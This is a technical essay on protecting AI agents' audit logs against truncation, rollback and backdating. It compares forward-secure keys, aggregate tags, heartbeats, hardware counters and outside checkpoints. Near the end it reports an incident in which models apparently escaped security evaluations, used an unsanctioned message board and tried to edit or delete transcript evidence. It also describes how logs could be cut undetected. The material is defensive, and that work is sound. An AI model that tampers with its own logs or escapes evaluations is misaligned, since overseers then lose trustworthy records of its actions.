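The last entry in this log is the most recent human decision. Suppose a supervisor lets an agent resume on Monday and refuses on Tuesday. If somebody removes Tuesday's entry, the log ends with a valid, signed permission. Fernandez suggests replacing the chain with a Merkle tree, and anchoring it in a public log when several organisations are involved. The tree alone would not expose the removal, since the root of a shorter tree is just as valid as the root of a longer one. Anchoring could expose the removal of any entries it covers.

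The thesis *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data* lists detecting truncation among the major difficulties in designing secure logs. Claims about signed logs often overlook this problem. The security section of Sahu's draft states that someone can remove the most recent receipts without leaving a trace in the others, but the abstract says that a verifier with only the records and the public key can detect the deletion of "any previously recorded receipt". The introduction makes the narrower claim that removing an earlier record breaks the chain, which is true as long as a later record survives.

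A reader who meets a claim of full tamper detection should therefore check whether the tests removed the last entry and what the verifier had besides the file and the key. If it had nothing else and the log has no recognisable end, no number of detected attacks can support the claim. Tests should also include cutting the log and then resuming it, and restoring an old copy of the whole log, because a defence against the plain cut may miss both. Wu and colleagues usefully specify that their guarantee covers truncation to any length below that of a checkpoint somebody has retained, but excludes every entry written since the latest retained checkpoint.

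## What can the log writer do alone to protect the end of the log?

An agent may run on a laptop without a network connection, or its operator may not want a third party to know how often it works. In either case, nobody outside receives a checkpoint while the log grows, so the machine has to protect its newest entries itself. Most methods for this require the verifier and the machine to agree on a secret starting key before the first entry. The verifier keeps a copy of the key somewhere else and does nothing more until the audit.

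### A new key for every entry

In the 1990s Bellare and Yee, and independently Schneier and Kelsey, proposed that a logging machine should keep changing its key. For each entry, the machine computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that only somebody with the secret key can produce or check. It then replaces the key with its hash,

k_(i+1) = H(k_i)

and erases the old key. The verifier has k_1, so it can calculate all the later keys and check every code. Schneier and Kelsey change the key with each entry, whereas Bellare and Yee change it at regular time intervals, as Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis explain in *EmLog* (2017).

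Suppose an intruder takes over the machine just after entry 8 of the example run, when it holds k_9. To get k_5 from k_9, the intruder would have to run the hash function backwards, which nobody knows how to do. Without k_5, the intruder can't produce a valid code for an altered entry 5. This property is called forward security, and it means that an intruder who steals today's key can't use it to forge entries protected by earlier, deleted keys.

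An attacker can remove entries 7 and 8 without a key, and by the prefix argument the other six still pass. But the changing key stops the attacker from adding new entries after the cut, because a new seventh entry would need a code made with k_7 and the machine has only k_9. The attacker therefore has to leave the log at six entries and make it look as if the run ended there.

Two widely available logging programs, syslog-ng and journald, change their keys as they run. The syslog-ng manual page *secure-logging* describes a module that encrypts each entry with its own key and discards the key at once. Journald's 15-minute keys let a verifier check an excerpt without the whole log, but they leave entries from the current period unprotected. Dörre and Ottenhues say that tampering with events just before a break-in is outside journald's scope, which is a serious limit for agents. The PocketOS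 agent's deletion took nine seconds, and an intruder who arrived ten minutes later could well find the entry still unsealed. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing* documents a platform that uses journald's sealing for its host and virtual machines and lets the administrator choose a different interval.

This protection depends on the machine erasing its old keys. Dörre and Ottenhues call erasure hard to guarantee and a research topic of its own. Anyone with a backup or snapshot that contains k_3 can compute every later key.

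Forward-secure signatures don't require sharing a secret key with the verifier, who could use it to forge entries, but they take up much more space. *FROG* (Yavuz and Behnia, 2022) presents such signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. One version produces signatures of 13,624 bytes, compared with 32 bytes for a common type of MAC, and some versions have private keys of up to 715,840 bytes. The signatures don't prevent truncation either.

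### One tag for the whole log

Ma and Tsudik proposed to merge the codes of all entries into one value, the aggregate tag. In outline, the machine starts from a fixed A_0 and computes

A_i = H(A_(i-1) || MAC_(k_i)(e_i))

for each new entry. It then erases the previous tag, the entry's own code and the key. After entry 8, the machine holds the eight entries, the tag A_8 and the key k_9. The verifier starts from k_1, recomputes the tag for the entries it receives and compares the result with the tag that came with them.

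An intruder who wants to present only the first six entries needs A_6. The intruder can't compute it backwards from A_8 without inverting the hash function, or forwards from A_0 without the codes of those six entries, which the machine has erased along with the keys that made them. The intruder can only guess, with almost no chance of success if the tag has 256 bits. If the intruder submits the six entries with A_8 instead, the verifier computes A_6 and finds that it doesn't match A_8.

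The machine must erase the individual codes. If it left them next to the entries, anyone could read the first six and compute A_6 without a key.

An attacker who has a backup made after entry 6 can still cut the log back to that entry undetected, because the backup contains A_6. A snapshot of the whole machine is worse because it also contains k_7, which lets the attacker replace entries 7 and 8 with harmless ones and compute a correct tag for the result. An operator who has kept k_1 can compute a valid tag for any log.

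If a single tag covers the whole log, one damaged byte in any entry makes verification fail for the entire log, and the verifier can't tell which entry caused the mismatch. *Practical and Robust Secure Logging from Fault-Tolerant Sequential Aggregate Signatures* (Hartung et al., 2017) aims to resist truncation and tolerate such damage while still saving space.

Several published schemes of this family turned out to be insecure or unproven. Ma and Tsudik also offered versions with signatures, so that anyone could verify the log. Shepherd and colleagues report that Hartung later found four attacks on two of these versions and on LogFAS, a newer scheme with the same purpose. The attacks let an attacker recover the secret key and forge log entries, so Shepherd and colleagues consider both schemes unfit for use. The version with MACs has a better record. Ma and Tsudik advertised provable security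 in 2008, but in 2019 Hirose and Shikata still described the security of the MAC scheme as an open question, according to their abstract in the online archive CPS-VO. They proved that a slight variant is secure under standard assumptions. Anyone building an agent log with an aggregate tag should use that variant or another with a published proof.

### Cutting the log and then crashing the machine

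The machine keeps overwriting the aggregate tag, so a crash during an update can destroy it. To update the tag, the machine reads the old one, calculates the new one, stores the new one and deletes the old one. The operating system may swap the last two steps to save time. If the power fails between the two steps after such a swap, the disk contains neither tag, although nobody has done anything wrong. The key can be lost in the same way.

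In 2017 Blass and Noubir showed that an attacker can disguise truncation as a crash. The attacker cuts off the end of the log, deletes the tag and the key, and crashes the machine. The verifier then finds a shorter log without a tag, which an accidental crash can also leave behind. According to Avizheh and colleagues, all secure logging schemes that existed at the time were vulnerable.

Blass and Noubir's system, SLiC, hides which entries are the newest. It encrypts every entry and starts with dummy entries in random order. Each new entry goes to a randomly chosen position, and the entry that was there moves to the end of the file. An intruder who sees the file for the first time can't tell which entries record the break-in. Cutting the end of the file therefore removes a random selection of entries, and the verifier detects gaps that no crash would cause. However, anyone who wants to search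 the log must first decrypt and sort the whole file.

SLiC assumes that the attacker sees the file only once. Avizheh and colleagues consider an adaptive attacker, who can read the file after every entry. This attacker can save a copy after entry 6, restore it after entry 8, delete the keys and crash the machine. SLiC accepts the copy because it is a genuine earlier state, with its entries in a valid random order. The threat is realistic for agent logs, because an administrator, or an agent whose tools can open its own log file, can read the file after every step.

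Avizheh and colleagues prove that no scheme can stop such an attacker if the machine has nowhere safe to keep its keys. They therefore assume a small protected memory that the attacker can read only after taking over the machine. It holds a fast key, which changes with every entry, and a slow key, which changes at random, on average once in m entries, so the attacker can't predict when. For each entry, the machine hashes the slow key together with the entry's number and changes the slow key if the result falls below a threshold.

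After a crash, the verifier uses the length of the log to calculate which slow keys (keys that seldom change) the machine could plausibly hold. If the attacker has restored a much older log, the slow key in the protected memory is too new for it, and the verifier distrusts the log. The verifier also distrusts the log if the attacker has deleted the slow key, because a genuine crash rarely destroys a key that seldom changes. The attacker can still ruin the log but can't easily pass off a shortened one as complete.

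The protection is a matter of probability. Let c again be the number of entries that an ordinary crash can destroy. The verifier can't hold anyone responsible for those. If the attacker removes c + l entries and leaves the slow key alone, the chance of escaping detection is at most

(1 - 1/m)^l × 1 / (floor(c/m) + 1)

where floor means rounding down. In their experiments, Avizheh and colleagues measured a rate of 500 entries per second and assumed that data could wait 30 seconds before reaching the disk. That gives a c of about 15,000, which they rounded to 2^14, and they set m to the same value. With these settings, an attacker must remove roughly 80,000 entries, or almost three minutes of logging, before the bound on the chance of escape falls to one per cent.

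That may be acceptable for a busy server, but it would not protect a log of eight entries. An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds produces only six entries in 30 seconds, so an ordinary crash could destroy entries 7 and 8, among others. The harness can reduce c to about one by forcing each entry onto the disk before it carries out the next call, which adds a little time per call.

The method is fast enough for agents. On a desktop computer, it logged about a million entries in 40 seconds, or about 40 microseconds per entry, compared with 96 seconds for SLiC and 2 seconds for a plain log. The same task took 324 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

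### What Nitro adds

The best recent results come from Nitro, a system that records what programs ask the Linux kernel to do. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) prove that a verifier can detect truncation of Nitro's log. They also state that Nitro "fully prevents log truncation attacks", but acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that software can't stop an intruder from wiping the disk.

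Nitro keeps an aggregate tag in memory and occasionally saves a copy to disk, so that a verifier who finds a mismatch can tell how far the log is still intact. Stored copies are dangerous, as the backup example shows. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, saved all its tags unencrypted next to the entries, and Zhao and colleagues show that an attacker can cut such a log at any point and always pass verification by presenting the tag stored there. Nitro encrypts each stored tag with a value that it derives from the current secret and then erases, so an intruder who arrives later can't decrypt the old tags.

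The log writer can also protect each entry sooner. Many loggers put new entries in a queue and protect them a little later, so an attacker who gains full control quickly enough can alter the queued entries, including those about the attack itself. Nitro computes the authentication code inside the kernel as it handles each event, then immediately replaces the key. The key for the incriminating entry therefore no longer exists by the time the attacker is in control.

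The proof assumes that, after the last honest entry, the intruder has everything on the machine and an encrypted tag for every position. Unless the intruder can break the underlying MAC, its chance of producing an altered log that still verifies is about 1 in 2^64, because there are 2^64 possible tags. The proof also requires that the auditor and the machine share a secret from the start, that the intruder cannot read the kernel's memory before gaining full control, and that overwritten values cannot be recovered. An operator fails the second condition because it has full control from the beginning.

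The proof also assumes that a final tag reaches the auditor, and Zhao and colleagues do not consider crashes. The latest tag exists only in memory, so a power cut destroys it. An intruder could truncate the log right after one of the encrypted tags and crash the machine. The log would then end with a correct stored tag, but the auditor would have no final tag to compare it with, just as after a real power cut. Nitro protects the end of the log against intruders who leave the machine running, but it needs something like the two-key method to protect against intruders who crash it.

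Zhao and colleagues tested truncation at the end of the log, which many tests of signed logs omit. They ran an attack that produces 25 relevant system calls, kept the records of only the first n calls, with n chosen at random, and repeated this 20 times. Nitro detected the truncation each time and correctly identified the unmodified entries.

Nitro adds less overhead than earlier loggers of its type. QuickLog2, the fastest of them, added 16 to 895 per cent to the computing time of the programs it monitored. Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower in stress tests and 2 to 10 times lower in everyday tasks. It was also about the same as or lower than that of eAudit, a logger with no cryptographic protection. Nitro needed about 65 megabytes of kernel memory and 345 megabytes for the program that stores the entries.

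It lost up to 2.2 per cent of entries in the stress tests, while QuickLog2 lost between 31 and 98 per cent. Even small losses matter, because an entry that the kernel drops before signing leaves no sign that it is missing, and one lost after signing makes a log nobody has tampered with fail verification as if somebody had removed the entry. An agent is unlikely to produce events as fast as these stress tests did, but the programs it starts might, for example when compiling a large piece of software.

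Nitro doesn't depend on the harness, so an agent without administrator rights can't write to Nitro's log or bypass it. However, Nitro records system calls, not tool calls. If the agent in the example sent its deletion command to a cloud provider over an encrypted connection, Nitro would record that a program opened a connection and sent data, but not what the command was.

### Closing entries and heartbeats

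A closing entry is more useful in a log whose keys change than in an ordinary signed log. An intruder who arrives after the run can't write a false closing entry after entry 6, because that would require k_7. The intruder can still delete the real closing entry and blame a crash, so the entry's value depends on how often honest runs crash and whether anyone investigates the crashes.

Heartbeats provide some of the protection that a long run needs before it ends. A heartbeat is an entry that the machine writes at fixed intervals even if nothing has happened. If heartbeats are due every minute and the log stops at 14:12 on a machine that was working until 15:00, 48 heartbeats are missing. An intruder who arrives at 15:00 can't replace them if the machine used a different key each minute and erased each key after use.

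Without heartbeats, a truncated log can look like one with a quiet period, as happened with journald. Dörre and Ottenhues explain in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice* that journald moved on to the next key even when it wrote no seal for a quiet period. After an attacker truncated the log, the verification program therefore treated the jump in key numbers as a quiet period. If each entry had used its own key, the jump would have revealed the attack.

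Journald had a second weak point. When it stopped, for example because the computer restarted, it sealed the log but kept the same key, since it might need it again a few minutes later. A period could therefore contain several seals, and nothing showed which was the last. An intruder could delete everything after the first seal, adjust a counter and carry on.

The repaired version writes a seal for every period, including empty ones, and marks the last seal of each period as final. This final seal serves as both a heartbeat and a closing entry, and the verifier requires one for each period it checks.

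The same study found a worse flaw, which let an intruder rewrite old entries. The verification program rejected a seal if its key was from an earlier period than the entries, but not if its key was from a later one. An intruder could therefore change last month's entries and reseal them with today's key, even though journald had correctly erased the old keys. Version 255 fixed both flaws, but older systems may still lack the fixes. Debian's security tracker lists the packages for two older releases, bullseye and bookworm, as vulnerable to the truncation attack.

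Dörre and Ottenhues point out that most computers rarely go 15 minutes without a log entry, so a gap is suspicious even without heartbeats. But an agent that waits overnight for a developer's approval writes nothing for hours. Without heartbeats, a truncated log would look like the log of an agent that is still waiting.

Heartbeats can stop for innocent reasons, such as a crash or a closed laptop lid. Journald's repaired version keeps the record continuous by filling in the missing seals after the computer wakes up. While the computer sleeps, though, its disk still holds the key for the period in which it went to sleep, so anyone who gets the disk during that time can rewrite that period and forge all the later ones. An intruder can also truncate the log and switch the machine off, and the verifier then needs other evidence of whether the machine was running. More frequent heartbeats shorten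 the vulnerable period before a break-in but can't eliminate it, and they use storage even when the machine is idle.

### Counters that only go up

Restoring a snapshot defeats protections based on changing keys, aggregate tags or heartbeats, but it doesn't reset a hardware counter. This counter is a number stored in a protected chip, and software can raise it but not lower it. The harness raises it by one for each entry. At the audit, the verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the current count, so nobody can replay an old answer. If the log has six entries and the chip reports eight, two are missing.

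Counting alone isn't enough, because somebody with a snapshot from after entry 6 also has k_7 and can write two harmless entries in place of the originals, which brings the total back to eight. To prevent this, the chip has to sign the head of the log together with each new count. A second version of entry 7 would then get the number 9, and the verifier would see that 7 and 8 had been used for something else.

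A crash can also leave the counter one ahead of the log, if the machine fails after the harness raises the counter but before the entry reaches the disk. A verifier has to tolerate this gap, so an intruder can delete the last entry and then crash the machine to explain the mismatch. Many counters are slow, and their memory wears out after a limited number of changes. A log writer may therefore raise the counter only once per batch of entries, which leaves the whole current batch exposed to deletion.

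A protected part of the processor can run the logging code itself, rather than only keep a counter. In *EmLog*, Shepherd and colleagues do this with a trusted execution environment, whose memory the normal operating system can't read or change. On a small development board, the system handled 430 to 625 entries per second with about 1 megabyte of working memory, though the protected logs took up five times as much storage as plain ones. That speed is more than enough for an agent's tool calls. However, an intruder who controls the normal operating system can falsify new entries before they reach the protected area. Protected storage on its own also doesn't show that a block of entries is the newest, since an old block opens just as well, so such a design still needs a counter to protect against rollback.

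Counters are the only one of these defences that can constrain a dishonest operator. Once the chip has signed entry 7, the operator can't set the counter back. But the operator can run the agent on a second machine and present that machine's log, so the verifier must know in advance which chip belongs to the run. The operator can also claim that the chip has broken. Because the operator owns the device, it can attack the hardware, for instance by measuring its power consumption to extract a key. Shepherd and colleagues exclude these attacks from their threat model. A verifier who relies on the counter is trusting the chip's manufacturer to have made such attacks too difficult and to have certified only genuine chips.

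## What do checkpoints held by outsiders add, and how much stays exposed?

A checkpoint held by someone other than the operator protects a log without special hardware, and the operator can't undo that protection. In the eight-entry run, the auditor holds a checkpoint with size 6 and root R6. If the operator later presents only five entries, the auditor rejects the log as too short. If the operator presents six or more, the auditor computes the root of the first six and compares it with R6. The auditor can therefore detect the removal or alteration of any of the first six entries, but the checkpoint doesn't protect entries 7 and 8.

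A customer who wants the same protection must get the checkpoint from the auditor, because the log writer could supply an old one.

Zhou (2026) measured this limit in *CATP*. The CATP tool checks the tool calls of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex against a policy and logs each decision in a hash chain. Zhou made a log of 600 entries and stored checkpoints from entries 200 and 400 outside the log.

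| Log presented | Check of the log alone | Check against the checkpoint at 400 |
|---|---|---|
| All 600 entries | Passes | Passes |
| First 550 entries | Passes | Passes |
| First 350 entries | Passes | Fails |
| 600 entries, with entry 100 altered | Fails | Fails |

Cutting the log to 550 entries removed 50 undetected, and an attacker could have removed up to 200 without detection. Each checkpoint is only 191 or 192 bytes. Computing one took about 180 milliseconds plus 20 microseconds per entry, and the agent doesn't have to wait for it.

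The version of CATP that Zhou released prepares checkpoints but doesn't send them anywhere, so the operator has to add software to send them. Ali and colleagues provide a hook for publishing the head hash of their log but don't run a service to receive it. Someone who installs either system and does nothing more has no protection against truncation.

### How many entries stay exposed?

Suppose the log writer makes a checkpoint every T seconds, and each one takes up to D seconds to reach an outsider who keeps it. A checkpoint made at time s covers everything logged up to s. The next one, made at s + T, may not arrive until s + T + D. Just before it arrives, the outsider's newest checkpoint still ends at s, so nobody outside holds a commitment to anything logged in the last T + D seconds. If the log grows by at most r entries per second during such a period, then

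exposed entries ≤ r × (T + D)

At a random moment the expected number is lower, about r × (T/2 + D), because on average only half an interval has passed since the last checkpoint. But an attacker who knows the schedule can wait for the worst moment. Also, r has to be the peak rate, since agents tend to work in bursts. If the log writer makes a checkpoint after every N entries instead, the limit is N + r × D.

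The table gives approximate limits for three agents. The slowest logs one entry every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, which fits the "thousands of records a day" that Mih expects of a busy producer. The fastest logs 4.3 entries per second, roughly the most that CATP could handle in Zhou's tests.

| Checkpoint interval and delivery delay | One entry every 30 seconds | One entry per second | 4.3 entries per second |
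|---|---|---|---|
| After every entry, 5 seconds | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| Every minute, 5 seconds | 2 | 65 | 280 |
| Every hour, 5 minutes | 130 | 3,900 | 16,800 |
| Every day, 1 hour | 3,000 | 90,000 | 387,000 |

With hourly checkpoints, even the slow agent can finish a run before any checkpoint leaves the machine. A shorter interval reduces the number of entries an attacker can remove, but the most important entry may still be among them. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so it could easily have fallen between two checkpoints a minute apart.

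For this reason, some designs schedule checkpoints according to what the agent does. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security system for robots controlled by language models, suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action in high-risk use and one per mission in a low-risk simulator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes collecting routine messages into periodic batches but committing approvals, privilege changes and calls to outside tools immediately.

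Brömme's motivation is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of internal security evaluations and gained access to other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Brömme, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and they also documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. Checkpoints held by outsiders would have protected only records that the system had captured and committed before the agents tampered with them.

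Sending a checkpoint immediately after a dangerous action still leaves D seconds in which an intruder might stop the checkpoint. The harness can close this gap by logging the proposed call, sending a checkpoint and waiting for confirmation before it executes the call. This delays each call by a few seconds, which is reasonable before deleting a database but not before reading a file. The method protects the record of the call but not the record of its result, which the harness can only log afterwards, and it requires an honest harness.

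Wu and colleagues tie the checkpoint interval to the agent's work cycle. In their system, LoopHarness, an agent works unattended in iterations. In each iteration, it takes on new tasks, carries them out, and saves a summary to its memory log if the outcome passes a check. Each iteration ends with a checkpoint. Their August 2026 lemma covers all entries except those written since the latest checkpoint, so at most one iteration's entries are exposed.

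The lemma assumes that the agent can't reach the secret key and that nobody can remove checkpoints. The second assumption is strong, because an attacker who could delete the newest checkpoint and the entries it covers could replay the previous one. The checkpoints therefore need to be somewhere the attacker can't reach. Losing even one iteration may not be a small loss, since it can contain several tasks, each with several irreversible actions.

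### What the Checkpointed Local Log requires

Mih's draft of August 2026 lets log writers, which it calls producers, publicly promise a maximum time between checkpoints. The log's entries form a Merkle mountain range, a variant of the Merkle tree made up of a row of complete trees, in which new entries never rearrange older ones. Each checkpoint contains the log's current size and commitment, the size and commitment from the previous checkpoint, and the time of issue. It can also state the promised maximum, called the cadence, in seconds. Producers don't have to publish checkpoints, but those that do must follow four rules.

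First, it must declare a cadence and make it known to every witness.

Second, the checkpoints must be continuous. A witness that vouches for continuity has to confirm that the "previous" values in a new checkpoint match the last checkpoint it accepted, and that the new log extends the old one. Suppose a witness has accepted a checkpoint for eight entries, and the operator then cuts the log to six and lets it grow again with different entries. If the next checkpoint gives 8 as the previous size, the operator can't produce a valid consistency proof. If it gives 6, it doesn't match the witness's record. In both cases the witness must refuse to sign and treat the failure as evidence of tampering, "never as an error to be retried". An honest operator who restores an old backup after a disk failure will cause the same mismatch, and so can't simply carry on with the log.

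Under the third rule, a producer that describes its log as witnessed must name the witnesses, so a verifier knows whom to ask for the newest checkpoint. They must be independent, and a witness that the producer runs itself counts only as a replica. (How many witnesses a verifier should consult depends on how likely they are to collude.)

The last rule forbids the producer from claiming extra protection for entries after the latest witnessed checkpoint. In the example, if the auditor counts as a witness, the operator could call entries 1 to 6 witnessed, but it would have to present entries 7 and 8 as no better protected than entries in an ordinary signed log.

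Witnessed checkpoints also limit backdating, because each one sets a latest possible time for the entries it covers. Mih puts the backdating window at the checkpoint interval plus the witness's delay, which is again T + D.

Suppose the log sends a checkpoint to an outside witness every hour, and each arrives within five minutes. The developer approves the deletion at 09:00, but the log writer dates the approval to 14:15 the previous day. If the entry had been logged at 14:15, a checkpoint covering it would have reached the witness by 15:20. The first checkpoint that covers it arrives about 18 hours after that, so the verifier has good reason to reject the date.

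Between checkpoints, the log writer can rearrange events. Suppose outsiders receive a checkpoint at 14:10, the agent deletes the database at 14:20 and the developer approves the deletion at 14:40. The log writer can still place the approval before the deletion and date it 14:15. The checkpoint at 15:10 then covers both entries in the false order. Inventing an approval takes seconds, so hourly checkpoints offer little protection when somebody notices an accident at once.

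Mih recommends, but doesn't require, that producers append each record as soon as it exists. A producer that collects records and adds them at the end of the interval can leave out the embarrassing ones, and no later check of the log will reveal the omission. Witnesses can't detect it either, because they receive only sizes and hashes. A verifier still needs the producer or another holder to supply any entry it wants to check.

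### When is a missing checkpoint evidence?

Suppose the auditor receives nothing after 14:10. If the operator never promised a schedule, the agent may have finished its work. If the operator promised a checkpoint every hour, the next one is overdue by 15:15 even if the agent has been idle. Mih's rules allow a new checkpoint when the log hasn't grown. Such a checkpoint works like a heartbeat entry, except that an outsider receives it.

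Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs activity in a customer's cloud account, already works this way. It delivers a signed digest file to the customer's storage every hour, even if there was no activity, according to Amazon's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. Each digest lists the hashes of that hour's log files and includes the previous digest's signature.

If someone deletes a digest from the middle of the series, the next one reveals it. Deleting the last three breaks no link, but an auditor who knows the schedule can see that three are missing. The customer can't forge replacements without CloudTrail's private key. When a customer stops logging, CloudTrail delivers a final digest as a closing entry.

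AWS also lists innocent reasons for gaps, such as the customer setting storage permissions wrongly or the service failing. CloudTrail tries to deliver the missing digests later, possibly out of order, so the chain can look broken for a while. An overdue checkpoint is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering. Innocent gaps would be much more common on a developer's laptop, so a single gap would prove little. Gaps that regularly coincided with accidents would still be hard to explain.

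A promised checkpoint schedule is useful only if someone watches for late checkpoints. Mih's rules make a late checkpoint detectable but don't require the witness to report it. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that noticing a deliberate delay takes an outside watcher. The number of exposed entries keeps growing until someone reacts. If checkpoints stop for X seconds, the limit on exposed entries becomes r × (T + D + X), so at one entry per second a two-hour outage adds 7,200 exposed entries.

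In both CATP and the Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues), the agent keeps working when the outside service is unavailable. Anyone who can block the connection can therefore extend the exposed period for as long as the block lasts. A stricter harness would pause the agent, or at least its irreversible actions, whenever a checkpoint is overdue. That would limit the exposed entries even if nobody was watching, but network failures would then interrupt the agent.

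### Testing the Agent Flight Recorder

The September 2026 paper on the Agent Flight Recorder reports one of the few experiments that tamper with the end of an agent's log. Bindschaedler and colleagues built the system in five versions. They started with plain text logging, then added one layer per version: a structured format, a hash chain, Merkle trees over batches of 100 events, and anchoring. Anchoring means placing a checkpoint with an outside service that the log writer can't alter, in this case a blockchain.

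The test log had 10,000 artificial events. The researchers ran each attack at ten positions, eight spread through the log and the other two at its last two events.

| Attack | Plain or structured log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork (two conflicting histories) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

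No version raised a false alarm. The 90 per cent is nine positions out of ten. The hash chain missed only the final event, because no later event contains its hash, so an attacker who targets that event will always evade the chain. The percentage has little meaning because it depends on how many other positions the researchers chose to test.

To test forks, the researchers recorded a second branch with a separate recorder and compared its batch roots with the ones the first recorder had anchored. Every forked batch had a different root. Without the anchors, both branches verified because each was internally consistent.

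Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that the Merkle layer protects the final events, but this result depends on the length of their log. The recorder seals a batch when its hundredth event arrives, and the log had 10,000 events, so the final event had completed a batch and was already under a stored root when the attack began. In a log of 10,050 events, the last 50 would have been in an open batch, protected only by the hash chain. A change to the final event would then have gone unnoticed, as it did in the version without trees, unless the recorder had closed the last batch early. If logs stop at arbitrary lengths, only about one in a hundred ends with a full batch.

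The version with trees but no anchoring also keeps its roots on the same machine as the events. The test attacks changed events but not the stored hashes, which an intruder who controls the machine can recompute. The intruder can also remove the last batch and its root, and the other 99 batches still form a valid chain because any prefix of a valid chain is valid. Therefore, only the results with anchoring apply to such an intruder.

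The paper acknowledges that, even with anchoring, detecting truncation after a takeover requires copies of the log on another machine. Events in an open batch have no anchor yet, and nobody can recover lost events from an anchored root, which is only 32 bytes. In the eight-entry run, an anchor covering entry 8 would show that the six-entry log was incomplete, but not that entry 7 was a deletion, and the operator could blame a disk failure.

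A copy of the log held elsewhere solves both problems, and the operator can encrypt it. The Agent Flight Recorder can give each event its own encryption key, so an operator can open three events out of a thousand to an auditor without revealing the rest. If the harness sends each signed, encrypted entry to an outsider as it writes it, the entry is safe once it arrives, and the exposed part shrinks to r × D. The outsider then has to store the whole log, and the operator has to be willing to send it.

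### What anchoring costs

Anchoring hardly slows the agent down. The full system took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain logging, and the hash chain accounts for the increase. Every hundredth event took about 4 milliseconds because the recorder had to seal the batch, or 30 milliseconds if it also prepared a blockchain transaction. These figures don't include sending the transaction, which can happen in the background. In a replay of five real coding-agent runs, with 38 events in total, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event.

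Fees are a bigger concern. Bindschaedler and colleagues made 100 anchoring transactions on a test network and measured the gas each one used. Gas is the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. From these measurements, they projected the cost of anchoring 100,000 events on Ethereum and on a secondary chain, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. The window in the table is the time it takes to fill a batch at one event per second.

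| Events per anchor | Window | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a secondary chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 500 seconds | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Halving the window doubles the number of anchors and therefore the cost. At one event per second, 100,000 events take 28 hours, so anchoring the log of an agent that runs around the clock would cost about two dollars a day on the secondary chain with batches of 100. On Ethereum it would cost nearly 6,000 dollars a day, which is too expensive for ordinary use.

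The gas use was measured, but the researchers assumed an ether price of $2,500 and gas prices of 30 gwei on Ethereum and 0.01 gwei on the secondary chain (a gwei is a billionth of an ether). The 3,000-fold difference between the two columns comes entirely from the assumed gas prices.

The windows also leave out D, the time the chain takes to include and finalize a transaction. A slow agent takes much longer to fill a batch. At one entry every 30 seconds, a batch of 100 stays open for 50 minutes, and the eight-entry run would never fill one. A recorder that counts only events could therefore leave a short run without any anchor. The recorder should also close a batch after a fixed time, such as one minute, and at the end of every run.

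### Where should the checkpoints go?

An anchor that works well against backdating may be of little use against truncation. A verifier needs a trustworthy time for one checkpoint to reject a backdated entry, but it has to find the newest checkpoint without relying on the log writer to detect that the end of the log is missing.

Timestamp authorities are good at the first task. The log writer sends a hash, and the authority returns a signed token indicating that the data existed at a particular time (Adams, 2001, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*). *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better.

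The IETF timestamping standard forbids the authority from examining the hash beyond checking its length and from identifying the requester in the token. So a verifier can't tell from the tokens alone which ones belong to a particular log, or which is the latest. If only the operator keeps the tokens, it can hide the last two entries of an eight-entry log by discarding the token for eight entries and presenting the one for six. The token protects the end of the log only if someone else, such as the auditor, also gets a copy.

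A public transparency log, such as the one the Sigstore project runs for software signatures, Rekor, keeps its own copy of what it receives. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the second version returns an inclusion proof but takes a few seconds to respond because it processes requests in batches. It no longer supplies a signed time, so users also need a timestamp authority. It has no search index, so anyone looking for an operator's newest checkpoint has to read through the log or rely on a monitor that does. Sigstore periodically starts a new log and freezes the old one, so a search may have to cover several logs.

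In the Agent Flight Recorder's blockchain design, a contract (a small program on the chain) stores each root with the sender's address and the batch number. A verifier who knows the address can look up the latest root directly. If the operator submits two different roots for the same batch, the first one counts and the second is evidence of misbehaviour. Many secondary chains rely on a single computer to accept transactions. If that computer refuses a transaction, the operator can submit it through the main chain.

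Brömme points out that a blockchain anchor shows only that the data existed by the time the chain included and finalised the transaction. When several agents submit anchors at once, fees and network delays can determine their order on the chain, so the log still needs its own sequence numbers and links.

| Anchor | What the verifier has to trust | How the verifier finds the newest checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
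| Auditor or witness | That party's honesty and storage | By asking that party |
| Timestamp authority | The authority's clock and signing key | From whoever kept the token |
| Transparency log | The log's operator and those who check it | By reading the log or asking a monitor |
| Public blockchain | That the chain stays available and its records final | By looking up the operator's address |

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain lets two organisations settle a dispute without agreeing beforehand whom to trust. This is mostly right, but the verifier still has to know the operator's contract and address, which the operator publishes separately. Somebody who first learns the address after an accident may have to take the operator's word for it. The researchers also built and measured only the blockchain version, so their argument rests on analysis.

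For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. If two parties have already agreed on an auditor, they expect a timestamp authority or transparency log to be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They recommend a public blockchain when the parties have no neutral intermediary.

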